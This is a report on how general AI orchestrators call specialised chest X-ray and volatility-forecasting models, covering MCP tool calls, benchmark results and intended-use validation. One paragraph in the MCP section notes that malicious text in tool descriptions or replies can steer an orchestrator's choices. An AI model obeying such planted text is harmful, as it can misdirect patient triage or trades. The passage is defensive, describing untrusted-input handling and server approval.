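# Specialised medical-imaging and financial-forecasting models inside general AI agent platforms, and how to assure them

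## What specialised models, orchestrators and assurance are

A specialised model is an AI model trained or adapted for one field or task, such as reading chest X-rays or forecasting how much a share price will move. Hospitals and trading firms have mostly run such models as separate programs, with a person or a fixed piece of software supplying the input and someone who knew the model's weak points reviewing the output. An agent platform is software in which a general AI model plans a piece of work and carries it out by calling other programs and models. The component that does the planning and calling, usually a large language model, is the orchestrator. The orchestrator can now supply a specialised model's input and receive its output, so a specialised model that has not changed since it was tested may have a different user.

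### What the models take in and return

A medical imaging model takes in the pixels of an image, or of a stack of images for a CT scan, often with a few facts from the file such as the patient's age. The simplest kind returns a class probability, which is a number between 0 and 1 for a condition such as pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). Somebody has to choose the threshold above which that number counts as a finding. Other models label every pixel as lesion or not lesion, which produces an outline that software can use to compute a diameter or a volume.

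More recent models draft a whole report in prose. These vision-language models take in images and text and produce text. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of outpatient imaging centres, described tests of one for chest X-rays. Its developers had trained it on more than 5 million pairs of images and reports. Researchers then trained it further on over 150,000 of SimonMed's own exams and tested it on consecutive patients from 143 centres. After this training, its sensitivity for lung nodules (the share of real nodules it detected) rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a modest rise in false alarms. A draft report doesn't show these figures to the reader. It combines the results of many detection tasks, each with its own error rate, in sentences that all sound about equally sure.

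A financial forecasting model takes in a series of dated measurements, such as prices or trading volumes, and a horizon, such as the next day or month. It sometimes also takes in outside variables like interest rates. The model may return a point forecast, which is a single number such as a return of 0.1% tomorrow. It may instead return a range, such as a 90% chance that tomorrow's return will fall between −1.6% and +1.8%. It may also return a probability of loss, such as a 3% chance that a portfolio loses more than a million dollars within ten days. The point forecast is the least useful of these for managing risk, because it doesn't show how far off it might be.

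A radiologist can look at the same X-ray as the model and disagree immediately, but nobody reviewing a price forecast can see the future prices. This difference affects every step that involves a human check.

### What an agent platform adds

On an agent platform, a person states an objective in ordinary language, such as "go through the overnight chest films and tell me which ones can't wait". The orchestrator breaks this into steps, sends each specialised model a structured request (a tool call), reads the replies and writes up the result. In doing so, it chooses the model and the input and interprets what a returned number means for the question, which people or fixed code used to do.

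"Orchestrator" and "specialised model" are best taken as names for roles in a system, because one model could fill either role. Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* presents an open model for developers of medical software. The model is specialised by training, and its larger version handles images. It can also detect when information is missing, call a tool to fetch it and help a clinician reason over the reply. It could therefore call tools or be called as one.

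### A reading queue and a trading position

Suppose a hospital uses a chest X-ray model's findings to reorder the films waiting for a radiologist. If thirty films are waiting and each takes five minutes to read, a patient who joins at the back waits two and a half hours. If the model flags a pneumothorax and the software puts that film first, the patient waits only minutes, and everyone else waits five minutes longer. One false alarm does little harm, but ten that move ahead of a sick patient whom the model missed delay that patient by fifty minutes. The harm from an error therefore depends on the length of the queue and the number of flags, as well as on the model.

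SimonMed does this in practice for X-rays of bones and joints. It analysed more than 510,000 of them from over 200 centres, from before it introduced the system in 2022 to full integration in 2025. Mean turnaround for exams that showed a fracture fell by 83.8%, from about two days to under eight hours. Turnaround for exams without a fracture also improved. Reordering a queue cannot by itself shorten the wait for both groups, so something else must have reduced turnaround too, such as changes in staffing, software or the reading itself. A before-and-after comparison does not separate those changes from the effect of the reordering.

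The financial case turns on volatility, which is the standard deviation of an asset's returns over a stated period: roughly, the typical size of its ups and downs around their average. For n daily returns r₁ … rₙ with average r̄,

σ = √[ Σ (rₜ − r̄)² / (n − 1) ].

Traders usually quote volatility per year. They multiply the daily figure by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, assuming that returns on different days are uncorrelated. A daily volatility of 1% is then about 16% a year. Past volatility is calculated from known prices, whereas a volatility forecast is a model's estimate for a future period.

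Now let that forecast set the size of a trading position. A common rule is to divide a risk budget by the forecast:

position = risk budget / forecast volatility.

Suppose a fund wants the daily gains and losses on a holding to have a standard deviation of $100,000. The rule gives a position of $10 million if the model forecasts daily volatility of 1%, and $5 million if it forecasts 2%. If the forecast is 1% but actual volatility is 2%, the fund holds $10 million and takes twice the risk it chose. A forecast that is too low is more harmful than one that is too high, which makes the position too small and costs the fund some potential profit.

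### Platforms on offer in 2026

Several companies sold or previewed agent platforms for medicine and finance in 2026, though the word "orchestration" covers rather different things in their announcements.

Google Cloud released Gemini for healthcare in preview to customers in the United States on 10 November 2026. In *Introducing Gemini for healthcare*, the company's chief executive, Kurian (2026), called for a governed "orchestration layer" across the systems a hospital already runs, and presented the product as an extension of Google's general Gemini agent, which plans the steps towards an objective set by an employee. The work is mostly paperwork. *Google Cloud Launches Gemini for Healthcare as an Enterprise Agentic Orchestration Layer* (Pennic, 2026) lists skills, which are packages of expert-written instructions, for summarising a patient's history, preparing a chart before an appointment,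 reviewing whether a treatment is medically necessary and determining what an insurer will cover. None of these involves reading an image. Outside specialists can add their own agents, such as an assistant for oncology guidelines. *Google’s Gemini for healthcare puts focus ‘back on human health’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers choose from general models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. These accounts suggest that Gemini for healthcare runs mainly on general models and data sources.

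The agent can read files from Epic and Oracle Health, two suppliers of electronic health records, but cannot write to them, so a doctor or nurse makes any change. Engadget's *Google turns Gemini towards medical paperwork* quotes the company's assurance that "consequential decisions remain in qualified hands". The value of that assurance will depend on how carefully those people review each case. A review of medical necessity informs a decision to pay for a treatment or refuse it, and a busy reviewer who sees only the agent's summary has not really weighed the case.

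In finance, Anthropic released ten agent templates in May 2026. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* describes each as a package of skills, connectors that give governed access to data, and subagents. The templates build pitchbooks, review earnings reports, check valuations, reconcile ledgers and screen banks' customer-identity files. The subagents are additional copies or versions of Claude, Anthropic's general model, rather than specialised models. The main agent hands them tasks such as choosing comparable companies. No template calls a forecasting model or sizes a trade. Forecasts enter as data. One connector leads to IBISWorld, whose industry figures include forecasts, and an application from Moody's supplies credit ratings. An agent that reads such a figure relies on a forecasting method it does not run, and may have no way to check how that method performed.

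The templates can run alongside an analyst or on their own on Anthropic's platform, which logs every tool call, for tasks such as a deal closing that lasts several hours. Anthropic writes that in both cases users review and approve the work before anyone acts on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic ships ten AI agents for finance* lists Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Citi among Anthropic's existing clients. Firms can adapt the templates and connect their own internal systems, so a trading firm could presumably add its own volatility model as another tool. The trading example assumes an addition of this kind, which Anthropic's product permits but does not include.

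Radiology products come closer to an orchestrator that calls specialised models. Imaging Technology News' *Jacobian Announces Update to Agentic AI Platform* (2026) describes the clearest case. A vision-language model called ARIES analyses the images and drafts a report, and an agent in Jacobian's reporting software adapts the draft to the habits of the radiologist and the department. When the radiologist adds a finding, the agent sends it to ARIES, which re-evaluates the exam and revises the draft for the radiologist to consider. The link with ARIES is a research-focused collaboration, so this is some way from routine care, but it shows a general agent passing new input to a specialised model partway through a job.

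United Imaging Intelligence (2026) says that its uAI HubAgent coordinates dozens of specialised medical agents and that its image-to-report agent detects over 500 kinds of abnormality. Imaging Technology News' *Philips to Introduce Multi-vendor, Multi-modality Enterprise Solution* (2026) describes a more modest system that centrally manages and orchestrates other companies' imaging applications. Specialised models read the scans, but the orchestration need not involve a language model, since fixed rules can route a chest scan to a chest application. GE HealthCare's InteleOrchestrator Clarity, described in Imaging Technology News' *New Capability for Seamless Reading, Reporting Workflow Now Available* (2026), is named as an orchestrator, but its AI layer supports summarising and reporting and leaves interpretation to the radiologist.

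Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves, much of it timed for the Radiological Society of North America's annual meeting at the end of November 2026. It is good evidence that the products exist or are in development, but very weak evidence that they work well.

### Validation, assurance and automated decisions

Validation means producing evidence that a model or system performs adequately for its intended use, which covers the task, people or market, inputs, users and decision for which its supplier offers it. Suppliers often leave part of this to the buyer. Google expects developers to validate what they build on MedGemma 2 for their own clinical settings. Fujifilm (2026) offers hospitals a marketplace of more than 300 imaging applications, which they can test and compare on their own data before adopting any. A hospital can learn from these tests how each application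 performs on its patients, but not how an orchestrator would choose among them.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a system is acceptably safe and reliable in actual use. A validation study can support that confidence but is not enough on its own, because the system in use also includes the software around the model, the people who rely on it and anything that has changed since the test.

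An automated decision is an action that follows from model output without a person deciding it case by case. The order of the reading queue is an automated decision even though a radiologist still looks at every film, because nobody decides which patient waits behind which. The trade is also one if the position follows from the forecast by formula and no one approves it. Sectra (2026), a Swedish maker of imaging software, is demonstrating automation of the reading itself, with autonomous and semi-autonomous analysis of routine chest X-rays. Clearance from the US regulator is planned for selected applications.

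The central question is what evidence about a model proves once another model decides when and how to use it. If the volatility model correctly returns 1%, meaning 1% a day, for the fund with the $100,000 risk budget, the orchestrator might mistake this for an annual figure. It would then convert it to a daily volatility of about 0.06% and size the position at nearly $160 million, sixteen times what the fund intended. No test of the forecasting model on its own would reveal this error. Similarly, at the hospital, a model that looks only for pneumothorax might correctly find none, but if the orchestrator then writes "no urgent findings", a patient with a different emergency goes to the back of the queue.

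## How an orchestrator calls a specialised model

The sixteenfold trading error happened after the volatility model had run. An orchestrator's call to a specialised model takes nine steps, starting when a developer registers the tool and ending when the orchestrator decides what to do next. The specialised model carries out only one of these steps, and ordinary software and the language model carry out the rest.

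### One call, step by step

A developer first registers the tool by adding it to the list that the platform offers the orchestrator. The entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs that gives the type of each and whether it is required. Together these make up the tool description, which is often the only information the orchestrator has about the model. In *Meissa* (2026), for example, a medical agent receives eight chest X-ray tools as schemas in its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a language model before any request. If a study found that a classifier works poorly on children, the finding would affect the call only when somebody had written "adults only" in the description or built an age check into the software.

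When a request arrives, the orchestrator compares it with the descriptions and selects a tool, or answers without one. If it selects a tool, it fills in the arguments, the values for that call, such as the location of an image file or the number of days to forecast. A language model generates these values as text, so it can write one that nobody gave it.

Code usually prepares the data. For an X-ray, it opens the file, scales the brightness values to the range the model saw in training and shrinks the image to the size the model accepts. For a volatility forecast, it fetches prices and turns them into returns. With P as the closing price, the return on day t is

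rₜ = Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁ − 1.

Small mistakes here can be expensive. If a company splits each share in two, the price halves overnight, but investors lose nothing. Code that doesn't adjust for the split records a return of −50%. In a 250-day history with typical daily moves of 1%, that false return raises the standard deviation to about 3.3%. A forecaster that projected past volatility forward would then cut the fund's $10 million position to about $3 million.

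The specialised model runs on whatever input it receives. Code around the model packages the result and sends it back to the orchestrator. The orchestrator reads the reply as text, interprets it in relation to the question, and either makes another call or answers.

Without its routing details, a request to a chest X-ray classifier might look like this, with the reply below it:

```json
{"name": "chest_xray_classifier",
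 "arguments": {"image_path": "/exams/0417/frontal.dcm"}}

{"pneumothorax": 0.04, "effusion": 0.81, "nodule": 0.22}
```

A request to a volatility forecaster, and its reply, might be:

```json
{"name": "volatility_forecaster",
 "arguments": {"ticker": "XYZ", "history_days": 250, "horizon_days": 1}}

{"volatility": 0.01}
```

Both replies leave out information the orchestrator needs. The classifier gives 0.22 for a nodule without its developers' threshold. If that threshold is 0.15, the score counts as a finding, and an orchestrator that applies 0.5 will miss it. The forecaster gives 0.01 without a unit or a period. Adding fields for the unit ("fraction of price") and the period ("per trading day") would remove the ambiguity behind the oversized trade, though the orchestrator could still misread them.

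The table gives one possible error for each step in each field.

| Step | Chest X-ray classifier | Volatility forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the tool | The entry points to last year's version | Two suppliers' tools have the same name |
| Describing it and its inputs | The text omits that the model needs a frontal view | The text omits that the model covers shares only |
| Selecting it | A request about a CT scan goes to the X-ray model | A request about a bond goes to the share model |
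| Filling in the arguments | The path leads to the patient's previous exam | The orchestrator invents a history of 30 days |
| Preparing the data | The code inverts light and dark | The code repeats an old price where one is missing |
| Running the model | The model scores a side view as if it were frontal | The model returns a forecast from too few prices |
| Returning the output | Labels and probabilities slip out of line | Rounding turns 0.004 into 0.00 |
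| Interpreting it | The orchestrator reads "no pneumothorax" as "nothing urgent" | It reads a daily figure as an annual one |
| Choosing the next step | It stops after one normal result | It sizes the trade without checking the date of the data |

Few of these would produce an error message. In most rows, the request is well formed, and the model runs and returns a plausible number.

### The Model Context Protocol

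With a shared format for tool calls, ten platforms and fifty tools need only sixty connectors, one for each. If every platform had its own format, they could need five hundred. The most widely used format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). The project counts close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This figure measures activity rather than users, because automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly.

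The program that provides the tools is a server, and the agent platform connects to it through a client. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, they exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a standard text format that one program uses to call a function in another. The server can offer tools, documents for the model to read, and reusable prompts. A hospital could put its chest X-ray classifier behind such a server so that any compatible platform with permission could call it.

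The Model Context Protocol provides remedies for some of the errors in the table. Its specification has the server return an error if the orchestrator names a tool that doesn't exist or sends arguments that break the schema. Under the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server can also reply that it needs more input before it can finish, so a forecasting server could request the horizon instead of assuming one. The same revision made the protocol stateless. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* explains that each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of the server can handle it without looking up an earlier session. That should make a logged call somewhat easier to replay, if the image or price history behind it hasn't changed.

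Other remedies are optional or incomplete. The Model Context Protocol lets developers declare the structure of a tool's output but doesn't require it, so a bare 0.01 is a valid reply. Tool names should be unique within one server, but a platform that combines several servers can have two tools called "volatility_forecaster". A schema can require a file path, but it doesn't check whose X-ray the file contains.

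An orchestrator can also make a correct call to a tool that doesn't suit the image. *X-Ragent* (2026), which presents an agent for chest X-rays, says that general tool-using systems don't address clinical validity, or whether a tool applies to an image given how it was acquired. For example, the heart looks larger in a portable X-ray of a patient lying in bed than in an X-ray of the same patient standing. A model that measures heart size may accept both images even if its developers tested it only on standing patients.

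Tool descriptions and replies are also a security risk because the language model reads them alongside its instructions. Corrupted or malicious text can influence which tool the orchestrator picks, what it sends to that tool and what it does afterwards. Under the protocol, clients must treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The platform's operator decides which servers to trust. A hospital or fund would be wise to restrict the orchestrator to servers it has approved and to review a tool again whenever its description changes.

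### How reliably models write the call

*MedCTA* (2026), a benchmark for medical agents, separates four decisions: when to use a tool, which one to use, how to structure the call and how to use the result. It criticises most earlier medical benchmarks for revealing little about these decisions. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) tested the first three decisions in November 2026 on 157 tools for imaging and biomedical research. They compared nine language models, each run with its reasoning mode on and off, against six agents of a different design.

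The System 1 agents, named after the psychology term for fast, single-step judgement, never generate text. Code turns the request into a series of multiple-choice questions, and a decision model gives a probability for each option. For an imaging request, the options in the first question are 42 tools and "none of these". The agent then asks whether the chosen tool can do the job, and declines if the probability that it can is below 0.5. To fill in the tool's arguments, the code collects candidate values from the request and the tool's schema, and the decision model picks among them. If the request lacks a required value, the agent asks the user for it with a fixed template.

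The main test had 1,952 requests, including 307 that none of the tools could handle. An answer was correct if the agent picked the right tool or, for those 307, declined to call one. The best System 1 agent was correct in 97.0% of cases and the best language-model setting in 95.2%. When Tzanis and Klontzas also required every stated value to be correct, the top scores were 93.9% and 91.3%. Choosing among dozens of tools is therefore a fairly small problem for either design when requests are clearly worded.

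The arguments were a bigger problem. Between 5.5% and 19.7% of the language models' calls contained at least one invented value, usually a setting or file path that the user had never mentioned. None of the System 1 agents' 10,888 calls did, because by design these agents can only pick from the options that the code offers, though they can still pick the wrong one.

Another 174 requests left out a value that the tool required. The System 1 agents handled 86.2% to 93.7% of these correctly and the language models at most 5.7%, but the scoring exaggerates that gap. To be marked correct, an agent had to call the right tool and leave the missing value blank, so a language model that sensibly asked the user for the value instead failed. A clearer problem is that the language-model setting with the best overall accuracy made up the missing value in 27.6% of cases. If an orchestrator made up a forecast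 horizon in the same way, it would get back a sound forecast for the wrong period.

Every agent did worst on 62 requests where a tool could do the task but not on the kind of input given, such as outlining an organ on ultrasound with a CT tool. The System 1 agents declined 57.3% of these requests on average. The language models declined 51.1% with reasoning on and 44.4% with it off. For about half of these requests, an agent would therefore have sent a specialised model data that the model was not built for.

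These figures cover only the calls, because Tzanis and Klontzas never ran the tools. The language models had no system prompt and all fitted on a single 48-gigabyte graphics processor, so larger commercial cloud models might do better. But most of the requests read like precise instructions from a researcher, and a vaguer one such as "Tell me which films can't wait" would leave the orchestrator far more to fill in.

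### Three ways to divide the control

Platforms differ in how much of this sequence they leave to the language model. *MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source agent for chest X-rays that leaves nearly all of it to the model. The model, GPT-4o in the paper's tests, works in a loop. It reviews what it has so far, decides what it needs, calls a tool and adds the reply to its memory. The loop ends when the model can answer, needs to ask the user something or runs out of time. The tools include models that classify diseases, outline organs, answer questions about an image, draft reports and mark where a finding is.

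In one example, a user asks MedRAX to mark the main disease on an X-ray. The classifier returns 95% for effusion, which is fluid around the lung, and 86% for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The agent picks effusion because it is the most probable and asks a second tool to draw a box around it. The steps are easy to follow, but the agent assumed "main" meant "most probable", when the user might have meant "most serious".

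A free loop can respond to whatever it finds, which also makes it hard to test. With eight tools, a loop that makes four calls can follow 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences even before the arguments vary, so no test set of a practical size covers them all.

In the second design, a lead agent delegates to specialist agents, each with its own instructions and tools. Microsoft's *Developing next-generation cancer care management with multi-agent orchestration* presents one for tumour boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment. The lead agent coordinates the others, keeps a shared memory and communicates with the people in the conversation. One specialist agent puts the patient's history in order, another uses a report-writing model to give a second reading of radiology images, and others stage the cancer or search for clinical trials. An outside company's agent can join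 through MCP if the operator approves it. In its disclaimer, Microsoft restricts the product to research and development and warns that nobody has established how well it performs in diagnosis or treatment. Microsoft's *Agentic AI in action* (2025) reports that Oxford University's oncology department had worked with the company to build three agents to summarise patients' charts, stage their cancers and draft treatment plans for a tumour board to review. A pilot at Oxford's hospitals was due to begin in early 2026.

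MONAI, an open-source framework for medical imaging, has a similar architecture. NVIDIA's *MONAI Integrates Advanced Agentic Architectures to Establish Multimodal Medical AI Ecosystem* describes a central orchestration engine that coordinates a radiology agent and a surgical agent. The radiology agent, built with Meta's Llama 3, calls specialised models as needed, including TorchXRayVision, the library of X-ray models that also supplies MedRAX's classifier. NVIDIA gives no test results for this arrangement. Even thorough tests of MedRAX wouldn't show how well it works, because it uses a different language model to choose the inputs and interpret the outputs.

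Delegation keeps each agent's job small and its list of tools short, but it adds a handover in each direction. If a radiology agent returns "no nodule seen, but the lower lungs are poorly visible" and the lead agent passes on only "no nodule", the tumour board doesn't see the caveat that might have led it to order another scan.

A fixed workflow gives the language model the least freedom, because developers write the sequence in code and the language model only fills slots. At the fund, it might take the name of a share and a forecast horizon from a trader's sentence. Code would then fetch the prices, adjust them for splits, call the forecaster, convert the units and calculate the position. The language model could still pick the wrong share, but it couldn't mistake a daily figure for an annual one, because it never handles the figure. Testers have one path to check instead of thousands,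 but the workflow can't handle requests its developers didn't foresee. The System 1 agents follow the same principle within each call, which has a fixed procedure, but they are free to choose which tool to call.

TissueLab, a system for pathology and radiology, falls between the free loop and the fixed workflow. *A co-evolving agentic AI system for medical imaging analysis* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how its language model plans the work and writes code but never processes the raw images. To diagnose fatty liver from a chest CT, the system looks up the criteria in a medical society's guideline. A specialised model outlines the liver and spleen in three dimensions, and code measures their density and compares it with the guideline's threshold. The software enforces simple rules about order, such as outlining before classifying, and runs independent steps in parallel. It also saves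 the intermediate results, so a radiologist can check whether the outline follows the liver, which is much better than relying on the agent's account of what it did. The plan remains a weak point, because if the language model applies the wrong threshold, the diagnosis can be wrong even when every measurement is right.

The fixed workflow looks like the best starting point for automated decisions, such as reordering a reading queue or sizing a trade, because the task is the same every time and flexibility adds little. The free loop makes more sense for open-ended questions about a single patient, when a clinician reads the answer before anyone acts on it.

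### Forecasting models as tools

A time-series foundation model should make an especially convenient tool. Its developers pretrain it on many series of measurements over time, so it can forecast a series it has not seen. An orchestrator could send it any price history and a horizon and get back a forecast range without further training. But a documented financial agent that calls such a model is hard to find. The survey *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (2026) cites work on forecasting agents such as CastFlow and Cast-R1, which concern time series in general rather than markets.

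The nearest documented case is *Structured Agentic Workflows for Financial Time-Series Modeling with LLMs and Reflective Feedback* (2025). Its agent draws on five forecasting models, ranging from a simple linear one to two transformers, the type of neural network that language models also use. None of the five is a foundation model, and models of these kinds normally need training on the series in question. The agent's root-mean-square error, a measure that penalises large misses heavily, was up to 30% lower than one rival agent's and 15% to 40% lower than another's. Both rivals were also language-model agents, so the result doesn't show that the agent would beat an experienced analyst choosing from the same five models.

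A side benefit of training a model on the series at hand is that a person or program has to check how well it fits. An orchestrator can call a foundation model without that training or check. The call is simpler, but it may be the first time anyone has used the model on that asset.

*Position* (2026) argues that a language model can use its knowledge, such as that a holiday raises retail sales, to direct the work, but should leave the numerical forecast to other software because turning a chaotic financial series into text tokens loses information. The paper does not test this claim experimentally. It mainly criticises universal time-series foundation models, which it says rest on a category error. Its full argument implies keeping the orchestrator and replacing the foundation model with something more specialised.

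### Do specialised tools still help a strong general model?

Calling specialised tools is justified only if they add something the general model lacks. Fallahpour and colleagues tested this for chest X-rays with their own benchmark, ChestAgentBench. They had GPT-4o write 2,500 six-option questions based on 675 cases from Eurorad, a peer-reviewed collection run by the European Society of Radiology. Each answer had to be verifiable from the radiologists' text for the case, and a quality check removed faulty questions.

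MedRAX answered 63.1% of questions correctly, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o alone and 57.9% for Llama 3.2, another general model. Two specialised models that MedRAX can call scored far lower on their own, with 39.5% for CheXagent and 28.7% for LLaVA-Med. Guessing would give about 17%. Tools that answer varied questions poorly can therefore still improve a general model's answers, presumably because the general model uses them for narrower tasks.

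GPT-4o wrote the questions, which might favour GPT-4o, but it was also the language model inside MedRAX, so any such advantage should largely cancel out of the gap of 6.7 percentage points between them. However, MedRAX had more steps in which to work as well as more tools, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. Tools also didn't help on SLAKE, an existing set of questions about medical images, where GPT-4o alone scored 85.4% and MedRAX 82.9%. Fallahpour and colleagues concede that MedRAX sometimes struggles when its tools disagree. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) addresses this problem by training an agent to learn which tool to rely on for each type of question.

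Li and colleagues found much larger differences with TissueLab. It counted the lymph nodes containing cancer correctly on 91.9% of 321 pathology slides, against 56.3% for GPT-5 looking at the images directly. In measuring how deep a tumour had grown, TissueLab's average error was about 2 millimetres and GPT-5's was more than 3.6 metres, probably because GPT-5 got the image's scale wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 also saw only a reduced version of each slide, while TissueLab worked on the original. The comparison therefore shows how useful tools are when an image is too large for the general model to take in, but not which system would read the same image better.

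Whether specialised tools still improve on a current frontier model working alone is an open question in radiology, and even more so in finance. Newer general models have replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-5, and research in 2026 has mostly addressed other questions. Tzanis and Klontzas scored tool calls without running the tools. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?*, have since updated their benchmark with more recent models, but they test them as orchestrators and trace many failures to passing one tool's output to the next. *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026) observes that research on tool use has typically concentrated on which tool to call and how to divide up a task.

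A specialised model can be worth keeping even when a general model matches its average accuracy. A hospital can freeze one version of a pneumothorax classifier, measure the error rate on its own patients and know that the same version will still be running next month. A general model would need the same testing for the same task, and again each time its supplier changed it. The specialised model's advantage is smaller if the orchestrator sends it films unlike those in the hospital's test.

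A fair comparison would give one current model the same full-resolution images, time and number of steps, both with and without the specialised tools. In finance, the next day's prices provide part of the answer with little effort, but the test has to use dates after the general model's training ended, because its training data may otherwise have included the outcomes.

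## Intended use and what a validation result covers

When a hospital measures a pneumothorax classifier's error rate on its own patients, it learns how well the model does one job in one setting. The description of that job and setting is the model's intended use. The term also has legal definitions, but the idea is useful without them. The table shows a possible full statement, with all five parts, for each of the two running examples.

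| Part | Pneumothorax classifier | Volatility forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate the probability of a pneumothorax | Forecast the standard deviation of the next trading day's return |
| Population or market | Adult patients of the hospital | Shares in large American companies |
| Input | The original file of a frontal chest X-ray | 250 daily closing prices, adjusted for splits |
| User | Radiologists | The fund's risk managers |
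| Decision | Which film to read next | Which holdings to query in the daily risk report |

Intended use differs from capability, which is what the model can do whether or not anyone has tested it, and from actual use, which is what somebody calls the model for. For example, a classifier intended for adults' X-rays might also be capable of reading teenagers' X-rays accurately, and an agent might actually use it on a toddler's X-ray.

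Google DeepMind's web page for MedGemma lists support for triage and clinical decisions among the models' capabilities. A note further down says the outputs are not meant to inform diagnosis or patient management directly. The two are compatible, because the list describes what a developer could build and the note concerns the model as released. But a developer who copies only the list into a tool description tells the orchestrator what the model can do without including this limit on its use.

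### Why a result belongs to a model and a use together

A use determines which cases arrive and how much each kind of error costs. For a model M and a use U, the expected harm is

R(M, U) = average of L(M(x), y) over the cases (x, y) that arise in U,

where x is the input, y is the truth and L is the cost, in that use, of giving the answer M(x) when the truth is y. A validation study estimates R for one model and one use. A new population or input type changes the cases, and a new user or decision changes the costs. Either way R becomes a different number, which the study did not estimate, although nobody has touched the model.

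The model may do better or worse in the new use, but the old result gives no reason to expect either until someone argues that the two uses are alike in the respects that matter. Such an argument is always necessary, because future patients are never the ones in the test. It is easy to make when the hospital, scanner and type of patient stay the same, and much harder when the model is moved to a children's ward.

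The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives very different scores for the same model on two sets of chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection. MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small model that reads images and text, scored 89.5 on one set and 41.5 on the other. Both figures are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over five conditions. F1 combines the share of real findings that a model detects with the share of its positive answers that are right. For the higher score, radiologists had settled the labels, and the testers left out cases with missing or uncertain labels. For the lower score, the testers used older labels and counted missing or uncertain ones as negative.

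The two sets also contain different images, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. The score of Gemini 3 Pro, a large general model, fell from 85.0 to 39.4, which suggests that the drop has more to do with the tests than with MedGemma. A hospital can't use either score to predict performance on its own images, because those will include the uncertain cases that the first test omitted, and the second test may have marked correct findings as errors because a label was missing.

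### Whether a broadly capable model needs a limit

One possible objection is that this approach suits only narrow models. Radiologists don't take a new exam for each hospital they work in, and a model that covers most of medicine could perhaps likewise handle whatever an orchestrator sends it.

A model's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. In the same report, Gemini 3 Pro answered 95.1% of MedQA's exam-style questions correctly but reached only 55.5% accuracy in classifying findings on MRI scans. MedGemma 1.5 4B scored lower on MedQA, at 69.1%, but higher on the scans, at 64.7%. MedGemma had trained on other scans from the same source, so the comparison favours it. Even so, someone who knew only Gemini's exam result would have expected it to score far above 55.5% on the scans. Newer general models may well read MRI better, but a hospital would need an MRI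 test to find out.

Forecasting benchmarks leave a similar gap. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) reports that Google's newest time-series foundation model has the best average rank among pretrained models on three public benchmarks. That rank only compares the model with other pretrained models, averaged over many kinds of series, so the model could still forecast the volatility of a particular share badly.

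Broad testing can support a broad intended use. If a developer tests a classifier on adults and children at several hospitals, the intended-use statement can cover them all. But the statement still has to name the decision the classifier will be used for, because accuracy can't settle how large an error is acceptable for a given decision.

### What developers say their models are for

Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, which covers the 2025 release, presents the model as a starting point for developers. Google excludes any use without validation and adaptation to the specific task, and treats all outputs as preliminary. It asks developers to test on data that represent their setting, including patients' age, sex and condition and the imaging device, and recommends non-public data because the training data may have included public test cases. Google had not evaluated this release on several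 images at once or on multi-turn conversations. Version 1.5 added support for scans made up of many images, but in the launch post, *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, Golden and Mahvar (2026) still caution that the benchmark results don't imply safety in any given medical application.

Google's developer documentation for *MedGemma* requires the same level of validation for a change to the prompt as for any other adaptation. When prompts were tuned by hand for tests of version 1.5, changes sometimes had a significant effect on scores. An orchestrator that writes a new prompt for each request therefore makes an untested adaptation every time. Google also suggests using MedGemma as a tool within an agentic system. A developer can do this and still meet the validation requirement by testing one fixed prompt and letting the orchestrator supply only the image.

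Microsoft's *CxrReportGen* gives a shorter, stricter statement for a model that drafts chest X-ray reports and draws boxes around findings. It has the same research-only restriction and warning about unproven performance as the statement for Microsoft's tumour-board agents. It rules out using the model for diagnosis or treatment, including reports for patient care. Whoever deploys the model must verify its outputs, comply with health law and obtain any clearances. *CxrReportGen-Premium* repeats these exclusions for a newer version. Neither entry specifies the patients' ages, the X-ray view or the equipment, so a developer has no list of conditions under which to test the model.

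A developer could look for one in Microsoft Research's *Model Card for MAIRA-2*, since CXRReportGen follows that research model's framework. MAIRA-2 needs a frontal view, and Microsoft Research trained it only on adults' chest X-rays. Microsoft Research expects it to fail on other parts of the body and warns that rewording its instructions will probably make it perform worse. These are sensible things to test in CXRReportGen, but they are not its stated limits, and the Premium version is built on a different base model.

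The equivalent documents for forecasting models contain far less about use. Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* gives the licence, architecture and pretraining data, but no intended users, markets or decisions. Google Research's *TimesFM*, the project's main page, adds that the open version is not an officially supported product and that version 3.0's downloadable weights are for non-commercial, non-production use. A fund that used those weights to size live trades would breach the licence. The licence does not replace a statement of intended use, though, because it allows research use and forbids production use regardless of how good the forecasts are.

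Amazon's *Chronos-2*, the card for a rival model, has the same gap, although it gives maximum history and forecast lengths and recommends a way to run the model in production. Google Cloud's *The TimesFM model* describes a version built into the company's BigQuery database as applicable to new data across many domains. It points users to a function that compares forecasts with actual values, which is a start on validation, but users must decide how much error is acceptable for each decision. Google gives developers who use MedGemma a list of things to validate, while a fund using these forecasting models has to write its own.

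### Four hard cases

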